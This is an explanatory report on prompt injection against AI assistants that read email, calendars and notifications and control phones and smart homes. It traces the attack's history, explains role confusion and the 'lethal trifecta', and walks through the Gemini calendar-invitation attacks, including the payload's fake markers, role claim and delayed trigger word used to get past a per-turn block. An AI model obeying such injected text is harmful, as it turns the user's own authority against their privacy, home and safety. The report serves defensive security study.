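# Prompt injection risks from assistants with access to personal data and device controls

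## How text written by a stranger becomes a command

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting the next fragment over and over. An attacker places instructions in text that the model will process, and the model follows them as though they came from someone authorized to give them. When such software only answered questions, the usual result was a silly or embarrassing answer. Attacks on AI assistants can do more harm because assistants can also act on the user's behalf. An assistant may read email, calendar entries, notifications and the screen, and it may send messages, start apps or operate the lights, locks and windows of a house. Other people write much of what it reads, and anyone with the user's email address can add to it.

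In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions, called the payload, into the assistant. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker leaves the payload in an email, a web page or an invitation, and the assistant reads it while doing a task for its user. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the system follows that instruction.

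In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025) distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which users persuade a model to break its own safety rules. He complains that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the model's vendor that doesn't concern them.

### What the model receives

A language model receives text, and in many products images, and returns text. It has no direct view of a phone or an inbox. Its context is everything it receives when it produces an output: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far, and any documents the software has fetched. The software splits all of this into tokens (words or pieces of words) and joins them into a single sequence.

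Developers use special markers to divide the sequence into roles, such as system (the developer's instructions), user, assistant and tool output. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), the developer's instructions are meant to outrank the user's, and the model should use tool output to inform its answer but never follow it as a command.

A tool is a function the assistant can call, such as reading a calendar or switching on a light. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers building on its Claude models, describes the process. The application sends the model the user's message and a list of tools, with the inputs each one expects. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and fills in those inputs. The application, not the model, runs the function. It then sends the model the whole exchange so far plus the result,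 and the model either requests another tool or writes its final answer. In this setup, planning means choosing what to output each round, given everything in the context so far.

Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* specifies that the application returns a tool's result in a message whose role is "user", inside a block labelled as a tool result. A stranger's email can therefore reach the model in the same role as the user's own typing, with a label to tell them apart.

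### A meeting title that opens a window

In a hypothetical case, an assistant has two tools, one that reads the user's calendar and one that moves the motorised windows in their home. A stranger has sent the user an invitation, and the calendar has added it automatically. The user asks the assistant what meetings there are today.

| Round | What the application adds to the context | Who wrote it | What the model outputs |
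|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standing instructions, descriptions of the two tools, the question about today's meetings | The developer and the user | A request to read today's calendar |
| 2 | Three meeting titles. Two are ordinary. The third begins like a meeting and continues with a sentence, phrased as the user might phrase it, that asks for the window to be open | Two colleagues and the stranger | A request to open the window |
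| 3 | A confirmation that the window is open | The window's software | A list of the day's meetings |

Each row is added to the rows above it, so by round 2 the model is working from the developer's instructions, the user's question and the stranger's sentence together. The calendar correctly returned the titles as they stood, and the application correctly ran a valid request for a tool that exists. The mistake was the model's output in round 2, which should have listed the meetings and noted that one title was odd. The answer in round 3 may look normal, so a user in another room could miss what happened. Security researchers have since carried out a similar attack on Google's Gemini with real invitations.

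The markers should have prevented this, because the title arrived labelled as tool output. Ye and colleagues studied four openly available models to find out why such labels fail. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and estimate which role the model is assigning to each token. The training text was ordinary web prose, with the same passages wrapped in each role's markers, so the probes could learn only the markers' effect. The researchers then took 200 real conversations and relabelled the users' messages as tool output. If the markers determined the role, the probes' "user" reading would have dropped to about zero, but it stayed between 76% and 88%. The models still treated text that sounded like a user's as coming from a user, largely regardless of its label.

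They also tested whether attacks succeed more often when this confusion is stronger. They wrote 212 framings around one fixed command to upload a secret file, hid them in web pages, and had an agent (a model working in the same loop of tool calls) summarise the pages. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieved the attacker's goal) was 2% when the probe rated the command least user-like and 70% when the rating was highest.

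The command never changed, so its content cannot explain that gap. A framing might still raise obedience in a way the probe doesn't measure, and Ye and colleagues probed no model above about 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Crude attempts also often fail. In a separate test of 100 attacks, a plain fake user command hidden in a web page worked 0–2% of the time on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it worked 26% of the time. The model could therefore output the request to open the window in round 2, but how likely that is depends on the model and on how well the stranger writes.

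### Where the name came from

The flaw is about as old as commercial software built on these models. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company privately reported the flaw to OpenAI, the maker of GPT-3, on 3 May 2022. Ten days later, a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, publicly asked whether services built on GPT-3 were open to "a prompt-injection attack". Willison (2025) credits that post with coining the term.

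The name "prompt injection" spread in September, when Willison (2022) independently proposed it in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. The day before, Riley Goodside had shown that when GPT-3 was asked to translate a sentence containing an instruction, it would follow the instruction instead. This happened even when the prompt warned that the text might contain directions meant to trick it. Within days, strangers on Twitter were making a recruitment company's automated account post nonsense and threats.

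In those examples the attacker addressed the software directly. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) instead placed the attacker's instructions in content the assistant would read, a method they called indirect prompt injection. They built a mock assistant that could search, fetch web pages, read and send email, consult an address book and keep notes in a small memory. In one demonstration, an incoming email made the assistant look up the user's contacts and forward the email to them, and it could then take over other assistants that read it. In another, the injected instructions made the assistant save part of the attack in its memory. After a reset the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to read back the last conversation, which brought the attack back.

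The mock assistant had no real accounts to damage, but Greshake and colleagues also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot. They placed instructions in the invisible comments of a web page and opened the page beside the browser's chat panel. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed in a jailbreak, but the same kind of text worked when it came in through a page. The researchers attacked their own sessions and reported no outside victims.

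### Why the database remedy does not carry over

Willison named the attack after SQL injection, a weakness that has affected websites for nearly thirty years. Programs use the language SQL to query databases. A carelessly written website builds its query by pasting a visitor's input into a line of SQL, such as one that looks up a user by name. If the visitor types a closing quotation mark and then a new SQL command, the database runs that command, which might delete every user record. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program gives the database a command with a gap in it and supplies the visitor's input separately, so the database treats the input only as a value, even if it looks like SQL.

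In 2022 Willison hoped that language models could have parameterised prompts, with one slot for instructions and another for data. One version of GPT-3 already had separate "instruction" and "input" slots, but text in the input slot could still override the instructions. Four days after his post naming prompt injection, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he had "no idea how to reliably beat" it. By April 2023 he had updated the earlier post to say that parameterised prompts were "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the then-current design of language models.

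David C explains the difficulty by comparing databases with language models. A database executes instructions and stores data as separate operations, and a parameterised query keeps the two apart. Inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". Role markers are tokens too and go through the same calculation as the text they label, so a marker can change the probability of an output but cannot rule it out. Developers can train models to give instructions priority, mark the data more clearly or scan for attacks, and these measures help to varying degrees. David C regards them all as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one, and thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

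The comparison also understates the problem, because a customer's name in a database is never supposed to be a command, whereas an assistant often has to act on what other people write. A user who says "sort out the plumber's email" wants it to do roughly what the plumber asks. Attackers exploit this. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people with plausible lies. The company describes a 2025 attack on ChatGPT in which the payload read like a routine office follow-up about a restructuring and falsely claimed that the assistant had authorisation to pass on an employee's details. In testing, it worked half the time with a user request that happened to fit the subject. Perfect labels would help against such an email, but the assistant would still have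 to work out which of a correspondent's requests the user wants carried out.

### Whose authority the assistant uses

David C prefers an older comparison, the confused deputy, which is a program that has legitimate authority and is tricked into using it by someone who lacks it. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 account of a mishap at Tymshare, which rented out time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging notes. Tymshare had also given the compiler permission to write usage statistics in its own directory, which held the billing records too. A customer named the billing file for the debugging notes, and the compiler wrote over the bills. Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler was acting for both Tymshare and the customer, with some authority from each, and had no way to keep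 the two authorities apart.

The assistant in the window example is in the same position. The user has control over the window and the stranger doesn't, but the assistant uses the user's authority to carry out the stranger's request.

Hardy's remedy was to give the program a separate key for each file, one that both identifies the file and permits writing to it. The compiler would then write its statistics with its own key and the debugging notes with the customer's, and a customer without a key to the bills could not supply one. This works because the programmer knows on whose behalf each line of the compiler acts. A language model has no such lines, and its request to open the window includes no record of which sentence in the context led to it. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and says designers should limit what a confused one can do.

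In security engineering terms, OpenAI describes an attacker as needing a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In the example, the source is the meeting title and the sink is the window tool. Some sinks look harmless, such as opening a web page. A web address can have data added to the end, so an assistant that opens the page can send the user's appointments to whoever runs the site. Security researchers call this exfiltration, the sending of private data to someone who should not have it.

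### The lethal trifecta, and the window again

An assistant is open to such theft when it has what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An email tool can supply all three by itself, since an inbox is private, strangers can write to it, and the tool can send messages. Willison lists fourteen products in which the pattern turned up between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Anthropic's Claude app. The vendors fixed almost all of these vulnerabilities promptly, usually by closing the outward channel. This stopped the models from sending data out, but they still followed injected instructions.

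Suppose the calendar assistant gains a third tool, one that opens web addresses, and the stranger's title now contains an instruction to open an address the stranger controls, with the day's appointments added to the end. The theft requires all three parts of the trifecta: the calendar's private entries to steal, the web tool to send them out, and strangers' invitations to carry the instruction.

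Opening the window requires no private data and sends nothing out, so an assistant that can neither read private data nor send anything out will still open it on a stranger's instructions. Only removing untrusted content stops both attacks, but an assistant that cannot read an outsider's invitation is not much use for running a calendar.

Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, a running series of posts, concedes that the trifecta covers only data theft and that other risks are "even nastier". Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) tries to cover those risks by widening the third property to "change state or communicate externally", where changing state means altering anything, whether a file or a window. Meta advises that an unsupervised agent should have at most two of the three properties. Willison welcomed this, then noticed that Meta's diagram marked untrusted input plus the power to change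 state as "safe". Meta changed the label to "lower risk". Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property was meant to cover any sensitive system as well as private data, so an agent without it could alter only things that do not matter.

On that reading, the window assistant has all three properties if someone has classed a window as sensitive. A ground-floor window at night is surely sensitive. Someone has to make that judgement for every tool an assistant can call, and on a phone or computer, part of it is built into the operating system's permissions.

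## What an operating system lets an assistant do

Android's designers assume that any app a person installs may be hostile. Each app runs in a sandbox, with its own identity in the phone's Linux kernel and private storage that other apps cannot open. A second mechanism, SELinux, enforces a fixed policy on which programs may access which parts of the system. Bayton's *What's new in the 2026 Android Security Paper?* (2026) compares Google's latest account of Android security with the 2023 and 2024 editions and finds that both mechanisms are still central.

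An app that needs something outside its sandbox has to request a permission, and the user sees a prompt if the data is sensitive. Google keeps narrowing these permissions. Privacy Guides' *Android Introduces New Privacy and Security Protections* (2026) describes changes that let users share single contacts instead of the whole address book and limit an app's location access to when they are using it. Apps with permission to read text messages must now wait three hours before they can see one-time login codes, because malicious apps steal these codes.

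Apple's iOS confines apps in much the same way. Windows is less restrictive, since a conventional desktop program runs with the rights of the person who started it and can open almost any file that person can.

An assistant is useful largely because it can work across apps that are isolated from each other. Google's *Overview of AppFunctions*, a guide for Android developers, gives the example of a user who asks for the noodle recipe in Lisa's email and wants the ingredients on a shopping list. Neither app can do this alone, because the shopping app cannot read the email and the email app cannot write to the list. The assistant does both, and in doing so it carries text that Lisa wrote from one app to the other. If Lisa's email contained an extra sentence addressed to the assistant, the model would receive that too.

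### What each grant adds

Notification access lets an app read other apps' notifications. Android alerts the app whenever a notification appears or disappears, according to Google's *NotificationListenerService*, and many notifications include the sender's name and the start of the message. Encryption in the messaging app doesn't protect this text, because the phone has already decrypted it for display. MITRE ATT&CK's *Access Notifications* (2019), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, lists malware that collected WhatsApp, Telegram and Facebook messages this way. Notifications can also carry malicious instructions to an assistant, since anyone who can message the user can put text in one. The OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerability Exploited via Malicious Notifications on Android* (2026) records that the security company SafeBreach attacked Gemini this way, and that Google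 has since patched the flaw.

Accessibility services exist for screen readers and other aids for disabled people. An app with this access can read the accessibility tree, a structured description of the text and buttons on the screen. It can also press the buttons and receive the text the user types. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Android passes typed text to these services in readable form even when it comes from a password field. The user has to turn this access on deliberately, but fraudsters have persuaded people to do so for apps that pose as utilities.

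Screen capture gives the assistant an image of the screen instead of a description of it. An ordinary app has to ask the user before each recording session. Google's own services can draw on a broader, continuous stream from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers, which the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* calls ambient data. The assistant reads whatever a stranger can get onto the screen through a chat or an advertisement, and some attacks use text too faint for the user to notice.

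Android gives the default-assistant role to one app, which the user can start with a button or gesture from inside any other app. Android can then give the assistant the open app's text and a screenshot, unless the user has turned this off or the open app blocks capture. Gemini also responds to a spoken phrase, and the Commission notes that listening for such a phrase can continue while the display is off.

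App links are addresses that open a particular app at a place the link's writer chose, such as a group chat, though opening one looks as harmless as opening a web page. The security researcher ndevtk (2025) typed a link to the chat app Discord into Gemini on a locked phone and tapped to open it. The app's contents appeared briefly on the lock screen.

AppFunctions, the framework in the recipe example, lets apps offer named actions such as "create note" or "send message", each with a list of inputs. Android indexes the actions, and the assistant searches the index, picks an action and fills in the inputs. This is the loop of tool calls from the window example, with the phone's apps as the tools. AppFunctions requires Android 16 or later, and Google still describes it as experimental and open to only a limited number of apps and assistants.

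Many apps offer no such actions, so Google is also building a way for Gemini to operate them through their ordinary screens. *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026) announced a preview on Samsung's Galaxy S26 and some Pixel 10 phones, covering selected food delivery, grocery and ride apps in the United States and Korea. The assistant works in a separate virtual window while the user does something else. Users can take over, but they see its progress only if they choose to look. Gemini can also change phone settings, such as turning off Bluetooth.

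An assistant can also control devices beyond the phone, such as lights and locks in the home. After a user links the account for those devices once, the assistant can send commands to whatever that account controls. Those commands often go from the assistant company's servers to the device maker's, so they don't pass through the phone's permission system.

### Built-in assistants and borrowed interfaces

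Which of these grants an assistant gets depends heavily on who made it. Zhang and colleagues distinguish first-party agents, which ship with the phone and have privileged access to its sensors and protected interfaces, from third-party agents, which outside developers build. Samsung's Bixby is a first-party agent, and Gemini on Android is in effect one too. According to Google's *android.app.appfunctions*, the technical reference for AppFunctions, only "trusted, system-privileged applications" can run them. In July 2026 the European Commission contrasted the "restricted access" of rival assistants with the full access of Google's own in *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*.

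Third-party agents use Android interfaces designed for other purposes. The five that Zhang and colleagues tested run on a PC and control the phone through the Android Debug Bridge, a developer tool that requires the owner to switch on debugging. In each round, the agent takes a screenshot, copies it to the PC and sends it to a model, then turns the model's answer into a tap or typed text.

These channels were not designed to carry sensitive data. One agent, Open-AutoGLM, enters text by sending a broadcast inside the phone, which any installed app can receive without requesting any permission. Two others do the same for characters that the debugging tool cannot type. Zhang and colleagues had the agents create a calendar entry containing a name and an account number, and a test app with no permissions captured the sensitive text in all 20 trials on each of these three agents. The other two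 agents do not use broadcasts and were immune to this attack. A version of the test app with accessibility access succeeded against all five.

That attacker already has an app on the victim's phone, a much stronger position than being able to send an invitation. The results are therefore more relevant to how much the borrowed channels leak than to what an outsider could do. A first-party assistant avoids most of this leakage because it has proper interfaces, but an injection that succeeds against it can use far more of the phone.

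The division will soon be less sharp in the European Union. The Commission has ordered Google to open eleven Android features to other companies' assistants, most of them by 1 August 2027. For five of the most sensitive, including screen automation and app actions, Google may limit access to assistants that meet privacy and security standards, with independent third parties helping to certify them. Google has until 1 February 2027 to publish draft terms. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, objects that certification gives Google back some of the discretion that the Commission's earlier draft had removed.

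The order helps security by giving developers official access, so they have less reason to ask users to leave a debugging tool running. It also adds risk, because more companies' models will have system-level access, and how vulnerable each one is to prompt injection will depend on how well its makers have protected it.

### Counting the routes

Every attack needs a source and a sink. If any source can lead to any sink, the number of possible routes is the number of sources times the number of sinks. A chatbot that reads web pages and can open web addresses has one of each, and therefore one route.

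An assistant might have five sources (emails, calendar invitations, notifications, the screen and web pages) and six sinks (opening web addresses, sending messages, placing calls, operating other apps, changing phone settings and controlling home devices). Each source can be paired with each sink, so there are 5 × 6 = 30 routes from a stranger to some kind of harm.

A new sink also adds more routes to an assistant with many sources than to one with few. If a user linked a door lock to the assistant as a seventh sink, they would see one new convenience, but testers would have five more routes to check, one from each source. The same feature would add only one route to the chatbot.

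All thirty combinations are worth checking, but they do not amount to thirty times the risk. Many of the routes are harmless, such as a notification that dims the screen. Others have a safeguard, such as a request for confirmation before a purchase. An inbox that anyone can write to also counts the same as a work calendar that accepts entries only from colleagues.

The count is too low in other respects. The route from an invitation to a web address is counted once, but it allows several attacks, because the assistant could add the day's appointments, the latest emails or other data to the address. An attacker can also combine routes, as Greshake and colleagues did when they had their mock assistant save part of an attack in its memory for a later session.

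### A locked phone that sends texts

Someone holding the phone may not need any of these routes. In July 2026 the technology news site The Register reported a fault in Android 16 that let people send texts through Gemini from a locked phone. *Google's Gemini lets strangers send messages from your locked Android phone* (Cluley, 2026) describes how this happens after the owner has withdrawn Gemini's access to the messaging app. Another person asks Gemini to send a text, and Gemini offers a button that leads to the PIN screen. Pressing that button and another one at the same time skips the PIN and sends the text.

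The intruder could then type the name of another disconnected app, such as WhatsApp, and Gemini would reconnect to it, again without a PIN. The connection lasted, so an owner who later unlocked the phone and checked the settings would find WhatsApp linked to Gemini.

Google told The Register that it knew of the fault, that the fault also affected phones other than its own Pixels, and that a fix would go out that week. On 23 July, Privacy Guides' *Gemini is Allowing Attackers to Bypass the Android Lock Screen* (2026) still described the fix as on its way, and none of the July accounts reports that it had arrived. The accounts also differ on how long Google had known. Gizchina's *Android Lockscreen Bug Lets Gemini Send Texts Without Your PIN* (2026) says Google had known since May, whereas Cluley says only that The Register had been receiving reports since May.

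A researcher had already described another way past the lock screen in May, through Gemini's Deep Research feature, and reproduced it on a fully patched Pixel 6a. According to the researcher, someone with brief access to the phone could switch Google accounts, read the owner's past conversations with Gemini, and set up lasting permission to call and send messages from the lock screen. The researcher says Google's 2024 patch fixed only part of the problem.

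In the July case, Gemini had the authority to send texts and the code that should have checked who was asking didn't, so nobody had to deceive a language model. This is another example of Hardy's confused deputy, but the cause was an ordinary programming error rather than an injected instruction, and programmers can fix such an error permanently once they find it. The attacker needs to have the phone in hand. SC Media suggests that a thief could use the fault to stage a fake kidnapping, but the reports describe no actual victims.

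Google also deliberately offers the option to send texts from a locked phone, and its *How your Gemini mobile app can help when your phone is locked* explains how to allow it. The fault mattered most to people who had decided against this option, because it overrode their decision.

### Limits outside the model

The operating system is arguably also the best place to restrain an assistant. Android's checks are ordinary code and do not depend on the model's judgement. If a stranger's email leads the model to request something in a banking app that the owner has not allowed the assistant to use, the request fails. Because Android handles the calls to every app on the phone, it can also apply one rule to all of them and record them in one place.

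Google's *Android's Agentic Future* promises that Gemini will automate a task only when the user asks, work only in apps the user has allowed, and seek confirmation before buying anything. While Gemini is operating an app, a notice stays at the top of the screen and the user cannot dismiss it. Android's Privacy Dashboard will list which assistants were active in the past 24 hours and which apps they used. Some measures were still only planned when Google described them, including the switches for allowing individual apps, the dashboard listing and a set of safeguards against prompt injection.

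The weak point in the argument is that Android receives each call without the reason for it. Like the request to open the window, a request to run an app function includes no record of whose words prompted it. The receiving app gets even less information. Starting with the Android release code-named Cinnamon Bun, Google no longer tells an app which assistant is calling, and it advises developers to treat all callers alike. A messaging app therefore cannot be stricter with an assistant that its developer has reason to distrust.

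Permissions also do little against an attack that stays within them. Approov, a mobile security company, acknowledges that Android's design limits an agent's reach, but notes that a tricked agent can still use every permission it legitimately holds. If a user lets an assistant read email and send messages, an attacker could trick it into forwarding private emails. Asking the user to confirm the message would help if the user reads it, but Approov expects some users to become complacent.

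Android also cannot monitor every tool call an assistant makes. Google expects assistants to choose between the phone's app functions and tools that run on remote servers, and Android cannot inspect what happens on a server. Many commands to home devices also run on servers, so Android cannot inspect those either. The lock-screen fault is a more awkward problem because it meant the owner's restrictions on Gemini could be undone from inside Gemini.

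System limits are still worth having because they cap the damage even when the model gets everything wrong. If Android blocked assistants from placing a call without the owner's tap to approve it, five of the thirty routes would need that approval, whatever the model had read. Applying the same rule to all six sinks would cover all thirty routes, but the owner would then have to approve every change to the lights.

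## Calendar invitations that hijacked Google's Gemini

The window attack from the opening example has a real counterpart. In February 2025, three security researchers reported to Google that a calendar invitation could make its assistant, Gemini, open the windows of a home, and sent videos as evidence. *Invitation Is All You Need* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes this attack and thirteen other scenarios. The researchers targeted Gemini's web app, its mobile app and the Gemini-powered version of Google Assistant, all in public use, but attacked only their own accounts and devices.

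The attacker needed little more than the victim's email address. Most of the attacks arrived as calendar invitations and a few as emails, and the researchers list shared documents as a third route. They call the malicious texts "promptware", meaning prompts engineered to behave like malware.

### One orchestrator and several agents

Gemini's design was more elaborate than the one in the opening example, where a single model had two tools. An orchestrator, which was a language model such as Gemini 2.0 Flash, dealt with the user, planned a series of tasks and assigned them to agents. Each agent had tools for one service. The Calendar agent could list, create, change and delete events, the Gmail agent could read email, and the Google Home agent could operate lights, thermostats and locks. On Android, a Utilities agent could open web addresses and other apps.

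Google had built in some protection against a hijacked agent. Only the orchestrator could start an agent, so the Calendar agent could not call the Home agent itself. Each agent also worked in a private context, and the orchestrator received only its output. These limits would contain an attack that stayed inside the agent, but the Calendar agent's output is a list of events, so an event title written by a stranger could reach the orchestrator.

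An invitation title that simply told Gemini to open the window would still have failed. According to *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), a later report from SafeBreach, the security company where Yair works, Google's protections stopped an injected instruction from immediately activating an unrelated agent. The researchers got round this by writing the instruction to take effect later.

### From the invitation's title to "thanks"

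The payload was the event's title. It opened with fake markers that seemed to end the list of events, so that the rest did not look like calendar data. The next part was a claim that the user had given Gemini a new role in running the home, and an instruction to do nothing until the user typed one of a few everyday replies, such as "thanks" or "great". The title also contained the window command, in the format Gemini's software used to call tools, and a closing marker that imitated the start of a user message. Nassi and colleagues did not test which of these parts made the attack work, but the imitation of the user fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models judge a text's role largely by how it sounds.

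The user began by asking Gemini about upcoming events. The orchestrator started the Calendar agent, which fetched the events, including the one with the hostile title. Gemini then showed the user the list without operating any devices in the house. The user might not have seen the hostile title, because the calendar display can hide part of a longer list. Expert Insights' *Google’s Gemini AI Agent Tricked By Malicious Calendar Invites* reports that the instruction was behind a "show more" button.

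The user then typed "thanks", the trigger word specified in the instruction. The orchestrator's context now held this word along with the question, the list of events and the instruction in the event title. The orchestrator called the Home agent, which opened the window.

This sequence followed both rules about agents, because the orchestrator started the Home agent and the Calendar agent shared only its output. The call to the Home agent also came in reply to a message the user had typed, and that message brought in no new outside content.

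Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google's Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) describes a flat in Tel Aviv where the lights go out, a boiler comes on and the shutters over four windows roll up. According to that account, the "window" that opened was a shutter. A burglar would still have to get past the glass, but someone outside could see in more easily.

A burglar would also have had trouble with the timing, because the window would open only when the victim next asked about the calendar and then said thank you, which might be at midnight or during a family lunch. But Gemini also runs on the victim's phone, so the victim could trigger the attack from another city and come home days later to find the boiler on.

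### Delayed tool invocation

Security researchers call this trick delayed tool invocation, because the injected instruction triggers a tool only after a later, harmless reply from the user. Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, found it in November 2023, when Gemini was still called Bard, and published it in February 2024 in Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini*.

Rehberger had noticed that hostile content, such as an image with instructions in it, could make Gemini use some of its tools, which Google then called extensions. Gemini would obey a command to search for flights, hotels or videos, but it would not call the Workspace extension, which gave access to the user's email and documents. Google had evidently foreseen the attack and blocked the sensitive tool whenever untrusted content came in. But the block covered only that turn of the conversation, meaning one message from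 the user and Gemini's reply.

To get past the block, Rehberger wrote an email with a hidden instruction that would take effect at the user's next request. Gemini read the email in one turn. In the next, it searched the user's files for a document about cats and brought the text into the conversation, though the user had not asked it to.

Google's rule treated outside content as dangerous only when it arrived, but the content stays in the context for the rest of the conversation. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* recommends requiring the user's confirmation for every sensitive tool once untrusted data is in the context, which would close the gap. The drawback, again, is that users would have to approve more of their own ordinary requests.

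In a 2024 post, Rehberger thought the impact was limited because Gemini's extensions could not yet write or change anything important and Google had closed the known way of getting data out. He warned that a new extension with write capabilities would make the impact high. By early 2025 Gemini could operate a boiler. Google had by then known about the technique for more than a year and had told Rehberger that it was tracking the issue.

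Rehberger's second demonstration, in February 2025, used the trick on Gemini's long-term memory. A document about Albert Einstein contained an instruction to save false facts about the user if the user gave a reply such as "yes". Gemini's summary of the document ended by asking whether the user wanted to learn more about Einstein. If the user said yes, Gemini saved a new nickname for them, an age of 102 and a belief that the earth is flat, and would remember these in later conversations. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact of the attack as low. Gemini displayed a notice when it saved a memory, so an attentive user could have caught the false entries.

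### Five classes of attack

Nassi and colleagues sort their scenarios into five classes, according to how far the attack gets from the text that started it.

Short-term context poisoning changes what Gemini tells the user within a single conversation. One invitation made Google Assistant read out a false diagnosis, then abuse and a wish that the user would die, in the same voice that normally reads the user's appointments. Another made Gemini recommend and link to a Kickstarter project when the user said thank you.

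Long-term memory poisoning plants something in the information Gemini saves about its user, so the effect carries over into new conversations. In tool misuse, the same agent that read the hostile text calls another of its tools. In this case, a user asked for the week's events and Gemini deleted one at random. The trigger was almost any English word, so practically any reply would have caused the deletion. The researchers also made Gemini add events.

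The attacks on the windows, boiler and lights are examples of automatic agent invocation, in which text that came in through one agent triggers another. An attacker who can write only to the calendar can therefore control these devices in the house. The paper repeats the window payload where the lights payload should be, presumably by mistake, but Wired's account of the flat includes the lights.

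Automatic app invocation starts other apps on the phone. When Gemini opened a web page on the attacker's server, the server received the phone's IP address, a network number from which it could estimate the phone's location. The researchers classed this as locating someone to a neighbourhood or town. The visit could also start a file download. Opening a link to a Zoom meeting launched the Zoom app, which streamed video of the victim to the attacker's meeting. This worked from an email's subject line as well as from an invitation.

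Stealing meeting titles took two invitations. The first made Gemini add a web address to its list of the day's events, with the titles of those events at the end of the address. The second made Gemini open that address when the user said "thanks". The attacker's server logged the request, which contained six meeting titles. This is the same theft as in the window example, but split between two events in the same calendar. A version sent by email leaked the subject line of a message in the victim's inbox.

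The attack could open other apps only on Android, because Gemini's tools varied by platform and the attack needed the operating system's permission to start apps. The Utilities agent on Android could open app links, including one to a Zoom meeting, but Gemini had no comparable way to start Zoom from a web browser on a computer. The attack therefore used the privileged position that Google's assistant has on Google's own system. In a more restricted assistant, the injection might have worked but been unable to open any apps.

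| Class | Scenario | Evidence | Authors' rating | Their estimate with defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Abusive message | Demonstrated | High | Low |
| Short-term context poisoning | Spam link | Demonstrated | Medium | Very low |
| Short-term context poisoning | Phishing | Argued from the spam link | Very high | Medium |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Disinformation | Rehberger's earlier work | Low | Very low |
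| Tool misuse | Events deleted or added | Demonstrated | Medium | Very low |
| Automatic agent invocation | Windows opened | Demonstrated | Critical | Medium |
| Automatic agent invocation | Boiler turned on | Demonstrated | High | Low |
| Automatic agent invocation | Lights switched | Demonstrated | High | Low |
| Automatic app invocation | File downloaded | Demonstrated | Medium | Very low |
| Automatic app invocation | User located by IP address | Demonstrated | High | Low |
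| Automatic app invocation | Zoom stream started | Demonstrated | Critical | Medium |
| Automatic app invocation | Meeting titles leaked | Demonstrated | Very high | Medium |
| Automatic app invocation | Emails leaked | Demonstrated for a subject line | Critical | Medium |
| Automatic app invocation | Worm | Argued from the email leak | Critical | Medium |

The researchers describe all fourteen attacks as demonstrated, but three were not. For phishing, they point out that an attacker could replace the Kickstarter link with a link to a fake login page, and that people may trust a link from Google's assistant more than one in a text message. This is plausible, and swapping the link is a small change, but nobody tested whether people would then type in their passwords.

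For disinformation, the researchers rely on Rehberger's memory attack, which they cite instead of repeating. It may have been hard to repeat, since SafeBreach later disclosed that delayed tool invocation had worked in the 2025 research on every tool except the long-term features, where Google seemed to have a stricter check.

The worm, malware that copies itself from one victim to the next, is the most speculative of the three. The researchers reason that an attack could extract the victim's contacts from emails and send them to the attacker's server, which would email the same payload to everyone on the list. They had shown only the leak of one subject line. Greshake and colleagues had made a hostile email spread in 2023, but only through their mock assistant.

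### How the risk scores come out

Nassi and colleagues rate each scenario by adapting ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for assessing the cybersecurity of cars. Each rating combines the scenario's impact with its likelihood.

The impact is the worst of four ratings, for money, daily operations, safety and privacy. For the window, the safety impact is "severe" because a burglar might get in, and the privacy impact is "critical" because someone could photograph the occupants. The privacy rating puts the window in the top category, one step higher than the safety rating alone would have. The boiler scores much lower, with "moderate" for its effect on the home and "minor" for the cost of leaving it on.

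The likelihood is the average of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3, with higher numbers meaning an easier attack.

| Factor | Score as found | Reason | Score with defences | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 | A laptop | 1 | A cluster of specialised processors |
| Expertise | 2 | A computing graduate | 1 | A researcher with a doctorate in AI |
| Window of opportunity | 3 | Any time | 3 | Any time |
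| Knowledge | 2 | The victim's email address | 0 | Details of the defences |
| Preparation | 3 | Less than a day | 0 | Several months |
| User interaction | 2 | A frequent request | 2 | A frequent request |
| Average | 2.5 | Very likely | 1.17 | Unlikely |

The first set of six scores adds up to 15, an average of 2.5, which counts as "very likely" because it is at least 2.4. Phishing is only "likely" because the victim also has to enter details on the fake page. This lowers its user interaction score to 0 and its average to 2.17 (13 ÷ 6).

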